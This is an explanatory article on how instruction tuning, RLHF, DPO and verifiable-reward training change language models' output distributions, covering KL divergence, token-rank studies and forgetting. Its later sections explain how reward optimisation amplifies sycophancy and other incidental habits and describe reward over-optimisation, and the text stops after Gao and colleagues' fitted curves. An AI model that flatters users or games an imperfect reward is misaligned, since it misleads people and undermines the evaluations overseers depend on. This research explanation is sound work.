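# How instruction tuning and RLHF shift the outputs of language models, and why it matters

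## What is an output distribution, and what does post-training do to it?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. To write a response, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until it draws a special token that ends the response. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to produce a base model. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. This phase, post-training, includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it changes the probabilities that the model assigns. Developers want some of those changes, but others, such as longer answers or a tendency to agree with the user,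 are side effects.

### From next tokens to whole responses

Suppose a model given the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" can continue only with "Bush" (probability 0.8) or "a Republican" (probability 0.2). After either one, it ends the response with probability 0.5 and otherwise adds another fact. These figures are invented. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

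| Response | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bush. | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Bush, and the governor of Florida was Jeb Bush. | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| a Republican. | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| a Republican, and the governor of Florida was Jeb Bush. | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.10 |

The four probabilities add up to one, and together they form the output distribution for this prompt. In general, for a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

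π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Real responses often run to hundreds of tokens, so there are too many possible responses to list, and researchers study the distribution by drawing samples. Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, small changes compound quickly. If training raises the probability of each token in a 100-token response by one per cent, the whole response becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

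Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave almost this prompt to two real models, and both correctly named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, then continued with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator, an executive order and a stray line beginning with "search:", much like text scraped from a web page. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, added only the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

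### The training pipeline

The classic pipeline comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) documents a newer pipeline at the Allen Institute for AI, which also released the training data.

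**Pretraining** uses ordinary text, and each training step raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues argued that a base model often fails to do what a user asks because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from being helpful. Some base models are trained on more than ordinary text, though. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" for Olmo 3, which they count as part of building the base model. Comparing a finished model with such a base model can understate how far the finished model has moved from ordinary web text.

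**Instruction tuning**, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but changes the training text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses and trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts. Training makes every token of a demonstration more probable, but it doesn't reward an equally good response that is worded differently. Datasets have since grown much larger, and other language models now write much of the material. The mixture for OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, contains 939,344 prompts, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

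The next step is to collect **preference comparisons**. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and the dataset covered 33,000 prompts. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so a fair share of the data reflects noise or honest disagreement.

A **reward model** turns these rankings into a score r for any response. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

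probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a gap of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices as well as possible. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the preferred response 72.4% of the time for labellers who had contributed training data and 69.6% of the time for labellers who had not.

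In the **reinforcement learning** stage of RLHF, the model under training goes by the name of policy. It writes responses to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, without human labels), the reward model scores each finished response, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The policy maximises the average of the reward minus a penalty for leaving a fixed reference model:

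average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL divergence, defined below, measures the departure. A larger β weakens the penalty and so means stronger optimisation. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses this convention. Ouyang and colleagues and Lambert instead multiply the penalty by β, so a larger β strengthens it.

The penalty is meant to stop the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the ideal policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response if there were no penalty, and that adding the penalty makes the ideal policy a reweighted version of the reference. For InstructGPT, the reference was the instruction-tuned model, so the penalty did not measure how far instruction tuning had already moved the model from GPT-3.

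**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It works on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, and minimises

−log σ( (1/β) × [ log π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen) − log π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) ] )

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. In words, training raises the chosen response relative to the reference model by more than it raises the rejected one. The penalty is now implicit, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that it holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy on the way there.

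The contrast within each pair can improve a model even when imitating the chosen responses makes it worse. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. Further instruction tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. They guess that the chosen responses were weaker than the examples the model had already seen, so imitating them no longer helped, but the model could still learn from the difference between strong and weak responses. No person compared these responses, which makes "human feedback" a loose name for much of current preference training.

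**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution and returns 1 or 0. Code is rewarded for passing test cases, and a response to a prompt with explicit constraints receives 1 only if it meets all of them. Open-ended conversation has no such check, so Ettinger and colleagues used another language model to score responses between 0 and 1. That part of the training is therefore closer to RLHF, despite the method's name.

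Several later training recipes weaken or omit the KL penalty that OpenAI used as a restraint in its 2022 recipe. The reinforcement learning objective for Olmo 3 has no KL penalty. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DAPO, a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, has none either, and that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used a penalty weight of only 0.001.

Developers also reorder or skip stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists Apertus 1.5, an open model that went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and a version of Olmo 3 that skipped instruction tuning. The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their full training methods, so detailed evidence about individual stages comes mostly from open models.

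### Two meanings of "distributional shift"

In most of machine learning, distributional shift means a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those in its training data. For example, more than 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, but Ouyang and colleagues found that it sometimes followed instructions in other languages.

The phrase can also refer to outputs. Given the same prompt, a base model and its post-trained version assign different probabilities to the possible responses. The following sections cover this second kind of shift.

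In RLHF, a shift in the policy's outputs is also a shift in the reward model's inputs. The reward model learns from comparisons between an earlier model's responses; for InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from instruction-tuned models. As the policy changes, it starts to produce responses unlike those, and the reward model still has to score them. Raheja and Pochhi list this as one of the two approximations that standard RLHF relies on. The scores become less trustworthy the further the policy's responses move from the reward model's training data. To address this, OpenAI collected some new comparisons on the policy's own responses and trained again.

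### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the KL divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all y of P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

To estimate the KL divergence of P from Q, one draws responses from P, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under P to its probability under Q, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

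The prompt about 2006 gives a case small enough to compute by hand. Keep only two outcomes: the response stops after the answer, or it runs on. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Post-training moves the policy to 0.9 for stopping and 0.1 for running on. Then

KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats

KL(reference ‖ policy) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats

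Researchers call the first reverse KL and the second forward KL. The difference between them grows quickly as the policy becomes more one-sided.

| Policy's probability of stopping | Reverse KL (policy first) | Forward KL (reference first) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

Reverse KL can never exceed ln 2 here, about 0.69 nats, but forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability for either outcome approaches zero. Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, so a response the policy no longer produces adds nothing to the sum. It becomes large when the policy favours a response to which the reference gives low probability. If the reference had given stopping a probability of only 0.01, the same move to 0.9 would have given a reverse KL of about 3.8 nats. Forward KL averages over the reference's responses, so it still counts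 those the policy has dropped. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates the difference by fitting a curve with one peak to a distribution with two. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on a single peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across both.

Instruction tuning in effect minimises forward KL, with the demonstrations as the first argument. The RLHF penalty uses reverse KL, so it does little to prevent loss of variety. Huang and colleagues measured both directions on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it to the point just before its scores on unseen competition problems began to fall, made that version the reference, and continued training with penalties of different weights. Weights up to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A weight of 1 prevented both the fall and any improvement. After 100 steps, the heavier penalties had greatly reduced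 reverse KL, while forward KL fell much more slowly. They conclude that the policy was abandoning ways of solving problems that the reference still used, with little increase in the penalty. The size of the gap between the two measures may not carry over to larger models or to training for conversation, but the asymmetry follows from the KL formula.

### Intended and unintended shift

Post-training is meant to change the output distribution. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and in tasks such as summarising a given text it made up information about half as often (21% against 41%). Neither gain would have been possible at zero nats from the base model. Dierking and colleagues describe narrowing as the intended effect, since it makes desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare, but add that the same pressure can make legitimate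 alternatives less likely.

Developers can detect and respond to some unwanted side effects of post-training because tests for them already exist. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and on translation from French, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. In the DPO experiment for Olmo 3, the average score rose, but the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

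Other shifts are harder to classify as intended or unintended. Labellers may prefer longer or more agreeable responses without anyone at the company having decided that the model should write at length or flatter its users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. The KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change was wanted. A policy that learns to stop after answering and one that learns to praise the question could both have a divergence of 0.37 nats from the reference, so someone has to read or test the responses to tell them apart.

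## How much of a response changes, and where?

KL divergence gives one number for a whole distribution, so researchers compare the base and post-trained models token by token to find which parts of a response have changed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, using a simple method that several later papers reuse. They concluded that post-training mostly changes a model's style.

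### The token-rank method

The method needs a base model and a post-trained version of the same model.

1. Give the post-trained model a question and let it respond by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random.
2. At each position in that response, give the base model the question and all the response's tokens up to that point.
3. List the base model's candidates for the next token from most to least probable, and record where the post-trained model's token stands in the list.
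4. Call the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is lower than third.

Lin and colleagues applied this to 1,000 questions with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. At 77.7% of positions, the token the chat model had written was the base model's first choice, and at 92.2% it was among the base model's top three. In one response, the answer "Chihuahua" was at an unshifted position, as were most of the facts about the dog's weight and length.

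They also compared Llama-2-7B with Vicuna, which other developers had made from it by instruction tuning alone, and Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version. The paper reports a shifted share of 5–7% for all three pairs. Their project page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), gives 5–8%, which fits the 92.2% figure better. The same kinds of token recurred at shifted positions: polite openings such as "Thank", connecting words such as "However", the start of a closing reminder ("Remember"), and words used in refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot".

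The differences were largest at the start of a response. After about five tokens, the chat model's token ranked better than fifth, on average, among the base model's predictions. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities also fell as the response went on. This is probably because the base model had by then received the opening of an assistant's answer, and pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the style in which it began. Refusals also tend to begin in those first few tokens, which matters for safety.

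### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the hypothesis in *LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment teaches the model which format to use with users. As evidence, Zhou and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a strong instruction follower.

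Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without further training. A base model given only a question may repeat it, invent more questions or add loosely related context. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and as few as three fixed examples before the user's question. Each example answer responds politely, lists detailed points and ends with a summary that includes any safety warning. They scored responses to 1,000 instructions on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. With URIAL, strong base models matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Lake and colleagues later also got assistant-like responses from base models by careful prompting.

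These results show that a light intervention can have a large effect, but *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that they do not measure how much of alignment is superficial. A prompt may reproduce most of a chat model's behaviour on ordinary questions and still miss something that training added.

Another problem is that the hypothesis never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities". Some critics, Lambert among them, took it to imply that performance on a task should level off after very little fine-tuning. They showed that on many tasks it keeps improving for much longer, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a length:

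C(task at score δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ, given the model's weights θ

On this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it. The "program" can contain a few training examples, a small set of added weights or a prompt, so different kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can be compared in bits. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit on it.

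Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Comparing checkpoints from before and after post-training, they found that pretraining made strong performance reachable, but getting it in full from a base model typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut that size by several orders of magnitude. The hypothesis that most of the ability comes from pretraining can therefore be right and still understate what post-training does, because a user who types one sentence supplies far less than a megabyte.

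### What the ranks leave out

A token's rank can stay the same while its probability changes a lot. Suppose the base model ranks every token in a ten-token response first, each with a probability of 0.4, and post-training raises each probability to 0.99.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of each token | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of each token | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the ten-token string | 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 |

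The token-rank method counts all ten positions as unshifted. Yet the base model would produce this exact string in about one of every 9,500 samples, and the post-trained model in nine of every ten. If the other tokens lose probability in proportion, the reverse KL is about 0.86 nats at each position, or 8.6 nats over the ten. The change would not show under greedy decoding, because both models would write the same string.

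This happens in real models too. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics with verifiable rewards. It examined the positions where the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that runs from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.69), exceeded 0.1. The trained model's top token was also the base model's top token at around 30% of these positions, and was in the base model's top three at more than 80%. The rank method would therefore label fewer than a fifth of them "shifted".

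The method has a second limitation, which comes from its second step. At each position, the base model receives the post-trained model's text so far, never its own. Agreement at 77.7% of positions therefore doesn't mean that the base model would write 77.7% of the same response on its own. It might turn the question into a list of questions, starting at the first token, and never reach the part about Chihuahuas.

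A small share of shifted tokens also doesn't prove that only style has changed. *ADEPT* (2025) applies the rank method to continued pretraining, which trains a model on more text to add knowledge. When all the weights could change, 5.6% of positions shifted in one comparison and 4.4% in another, close to the figures for chat models. The match may be partly luck, because the models and texts differ from Lin and colleagues', but it is enough to show that a model can't be assumed to have learned nothing of substance just because few tokens shifted.

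### A few tokens can decide the outcome

*Sparse but Critical* also tests how much the changed tokens matter. One model writes the response, but the other supplies the next token wherever their next-token probabilities differ by more than a set amount. The Qwen team ran this test on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and sampled 32 responses to each problem. They used two training recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO, of which DAPO allows larger changes.

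| Recipe | Model that writes most of the response | Tokens replaced per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Inserting a few dozen of SimpleRL's tokens into the base model's output was enough to reproduce SimpleRL's whole gain, and inserting a few dozen of the base model's tokens into SimpleRL's output erased it. The base model's tokens mostly looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have called the two options interchangeable, but the substitutions still changed the rest of the solution.

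The base model wrote more than 90% of each successful solution, which supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis can cite as evidence. But it could not have chosen the other tokens without the trained model, which supplied them, and a comparison of the two models determined where they went. Reinforcement learning on mathematics is superficial in the sense that it changes few tokens, but a rise from 8% to 44% is hard to describe as unimportant.

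In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. They took responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which is trained to write out long chains of thought before answering, and checked how often smaller models from the same family would have ranked a different token first. Disagreement between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base model falls as the response goes on and stays low, as Lin and colleagues had found. With the reasoning model, disagreement fell to about 20% of positions and then rose to about 30%.

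The smaller models had 1.5 billion parameters, so size and training could both contribute to the gap. However, a reasoning model of the same size disagreed little with the large one throughout, which suggests that size is not the main cause. The curves by position may also mislead. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) warns that when reasoning traces vary in length, the later points in rank comparisons by absolute position come only from the longer responses.

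These tokens make the argument less clear-cut. Many were words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and they clustered at the beginnings of sentences. Disagreement fell from about 40% to 15% within the first few tokens of a sentence. Li and colleagues describe these words as stylistic, but when a reasoning model begins a sentence with "wait", it often goes on to check the previous step, and the check can change the answer. When the researchers let the large model write the openings of sentences and a small model finish them, the pair kept 86–100% of the large model's performance on four benchmarks.

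### How far supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning move a model

Comparing Lin and colleagues' three pairs does not separate the effects of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The chat version of Llama 2 had both kinds of training, and its shifted share was similar to that of the models with instruction tuning alone. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, used the rank method to compare the two kinds of training on reasoning problems they had derived from programming contests. Their reinforcement learning algorithm was GRPO, in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt (eight here) and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then raises the probability of the responses that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

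| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B to its chat version (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Continued pretraining, first comparison (*ADEPT*) | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Continued pretraining, second comparison (*ADEPT*) | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| SFT (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

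SFT shifted more than twenty times as many positions as GRPO. The shifted words after SFT included many from the wording of the tasks, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid", while those after GRPO were more often calculation words, such as "count", "sum" and "determined".

The comparison is uneven. SFT ran for about 1,500 steps, while GRPO ran for 190 steps at a fifth of the learning rate. The "base" models, the checkpoints Zhang and colleagues started from, had also already been post-trained. Still, GRPO's smaller shift was not simply the result of less learning, since on Qwen3-8B it raised the average general reasoning score from 60.2 to 63.8, while SFT raised it to 61.7.

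Other comparisons also found that reinforcement learning changes fewer tokens than SFT. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) trained a true base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics with each method. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while SFT shifted many more tokens, including some irrelevant to the task. In *Sparse but Critical*, divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98% of positions after SimpleRL and more than 83% after DAPO, while SFT on the same base model changed far more positions. DAPO doesn't use a KL penalty, so the penalty can't be the only reason reinforcement learning changes so few tokens.

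All of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics. Reinforcement learning against a reward model in open-ended conversation may behave differently, because many more of the tokens in a conversational response can affect its score.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning stays close to its starting point, even without a penalty to hold it there, because the model trains on its own responses. Among all the ways of solving a new task, they say, this training favours those closest to the original model in KL divergence.

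In an invented example, a question has three correct responses, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.09 and 0.01. The remaining 0.4 goes to wrong responses. Reinforcement learning draws samples from the model and reinforces the correct ones. The third response is rarely sampled, so it gets little reinforcement. If training only removes the wrong responses and scales up the rest in proportion, the probabilities become about 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02, and the reverse KL from the starting model is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. If an SFT dataset instead contains only the third response, training moves all the probability to that response, and the reverse KL is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the reverse KL is nine times as large for the second.

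Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards of 0 or 1, under simplifying assumptions about which policies the model can represent. They then connect distance with forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model is trained on something new. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with GRPO kept more of their earlier abilities. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses on the unrelated benchmarks.

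To look for the cause, they used a network small enough to train to completion many times. It first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. In this second task, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. The forward KL from the original network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Reverse KL accounted for 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34–58%. In the language models, the figure for KL was 71%. The proof concerns reverse KL, but forward KL was the best predictor, so the theory doesn't quite match the measurements, although the two predicted forgetting almost equally well in this experiment.

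Further tests suggest that forgetting depends on how far the outputs move from the original ones, not on the choice of algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network with SFT on labels calculated to be as close as possible to its original outputs, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results. They also tested Lai and colleagues' proposal that learning from wrong answers protects against forgetting. A method that trained only on the model's own correct responses did about as well as GRPO, while a method that used both right and wrong responses from outside sources did about as badly as SFT.

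Reinforcement learning can forget less than SFT, even though RLHF's reverse KL penalty allows a policy to drop some of the reference model's responses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) examines why, using simple bell curves. SFT can forget less if the starting distribution has one peak. If it has several, which is probably closer to a language model, reinforcement learning can move one peak towards the new task and leave the others where they are. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result by theory. In its analysis, SFT on new data alone ends with no probability on the old behaviour, and if a tenth of the training data is old material, a tenth of the probability stays there. Reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour, but only under the assumption that its target explicitly includes that behaviour.

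Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small and medium-sized models and cannot explain why a larger shift on one task should damage another. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) later reported a result that goes against their rule. The model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skill than the SFT model did, despite a larger output KL. SFT had changed the outputs less but had reorganised more of the internal components that the earlier task relied on. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its other skills, and developers still have to test for them.

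## Why does optimising a reward enlarge small biases?

Reinforcement learning can turn an occasional habit into a near-constant one while changing few tokens. This happens because the policy that maximises the RLHF objective raises the odds of a favoured trait exponentially, even when the reward model favours that trait only slightly and for no good reason.

### The ideal policy

RLHF maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty, which has a weight of 1/β. For each prompt x, a single distribution does this best:

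π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) over all responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, rewrite the objective for any policy π as

(1/β) × [ ln Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*) ]

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*. If two responses differ in reward by Δ, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp(β × Δ).

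Suppose that 30% of the reference model's responses to a prompt open by praising the question. The praise doesn't affect the quality of the answers, but the reward model gives responses with it one extra unit of reward. The odds of praise are 3 to 7 under the reference model, and the ideal policy multiplies them by e^β.

| β | Share of responses with praise | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
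| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 98% | 1.11 |

At β = 3, an occasional habit has become nearly universal, yet the KL divergence from the reference model is less than one nat. The divergence cannot exceed ln(1/0.3), about 1.2 nats, which is its value for a policy that always praises and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions. The KL penalty is therefore a weak defence against habits that the reference model already shows fairly often.

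A one-unit gap in reward reflects a 73% preference among labellers, but a much weaker preference has the same effect if β is larger. If labellers choose praise 55% of the time, the gap in reward is only 0.2, but at β = 20 the share of responses with praise still reaches 96%. Dierking and colleagues point out that this is how a slight majority among labellers can become a strong preference in the model. As β grows, the target distribution moves towards giving all its probability to the response with the highest reward.

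### Which traits grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about how the ideal policy changes any trait g:

change in the average of g = Cov( g, exp(β × r) ) / Z

The covariance is computed over the reference model's responses to the prompt, and is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. A trait therefore grows exactly when the responses with more of it tend to have higher exponentiated reward. Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to agreement with users who are wrong, but g could also be the number of headings or the presence of an apology. A trait can grow even if the reward model doesn't respond to it directly. If responses with headings also tend to be longer, a reward for headings makes responses longer too.

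For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the result becomes

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the trait's share under the reference model, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × r) among responses with and without it. In the praise example at β = 1, this gives 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%.

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the reference model almost always or almost never shows the trait. The same unit of extra reward therefore has very different effects:

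| Share under the reference model | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.95% |

A moderate reweighting adds little to the share of a trait found in 99% of responses, because it has almost no room to grow, or to that of a trait found in 1%, because too few responses carry it. Rare traits grow more as optimisation gets stronger, as the last column shows. Only a trait with a probability of exactly zero is sure not to grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the penalty prevents the trained model from giving any probability to a response that the reference model rules out.

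Stronger optimisation can also reverse the direction of the effect. When β is small, the change is approximately β × Cov(g, r), so a yes-or-no trait becomes more common if responses with it have a higher average reward. When β is large, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few of these can reverse the direction of the change. In an invented example, responses without praise all score 0, while 95% of those with praise score −0.5 and the other 5% score +5. Responses with praise have a lower average reward, so at β = 0.1 their share falls slightly, from 30% to 29.7%. At β = 1, it rises to 77%. A developer who checks only the average reward of responses with a trait could therefore miss a habit that strong optimisation will produce.

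The theorem describes an ideal policy, but its simpler form, with the plain reward in place of the exponential, has done well in a direct test. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained a reward model in eight ways that raised or lowered its scores for headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before any reinforcement learning, they sampled responses from six starting policies with 1.7 billion parameters, computed each feature's covariance with the change in reward, and fixed their forecasts. They then did 54 training runs, including controls.

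The researchers excluded two of the eight versions, under a rule set in advance, because responses ran on to the length limit. In the other six, 20 of the 24 forecasts had the same sign for every starting policy, and all 20 were right after 200 steps. The covariance explained 82% of the changes in headings, list markers and length, while a forecast based only on how much the reward model valued each feature explained 50%. Almost all of the difference came from length, where the covariance explained 84% and the simpler forecast 7%. Length changed because longer responses also tended to have the features whose reward had changed, although nobody had directly altered the reward for length.

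### Best-of-N selection

A reward model can also shift outputs without any training of the policy. In best-of-N selection, a program draws N responses from the reference model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching theorem:

change in the average of g = N × Cov( g, U^(N−1) )

where U is the proportion of the reference model's responses that score no higher than the given one. N now does the work of β. Raising U to a higher power puts more weight on the very best-scoring responses, so a trait that is more common among them than elsewhere becomes more common in the output.

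If praise outweighed everything else in the reward, the program would return a response without praise only when all N candidates lacked it. The share of responses with praise would be 1 − 0.7^N, which is 51% for two candidates, 76% for four and 94% for eight. The KL divergence from the reference model is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 0.64 nats for four candidates. Researchers often use best-of-N to study optimisation because it needs no training run and they can calculate this divergence exactly.

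### Reward over-optimisation

The praise in these examples was harmless. But a reward model can give high scores to bad responses, and this becomes more likely as the policy's responses become less like those the reward model learned from. Beyond some point, the policy's score keeps rising while its responses get worse. This is called reward over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

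Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

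The gold score first rose and then fell. Two curves fitted it well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

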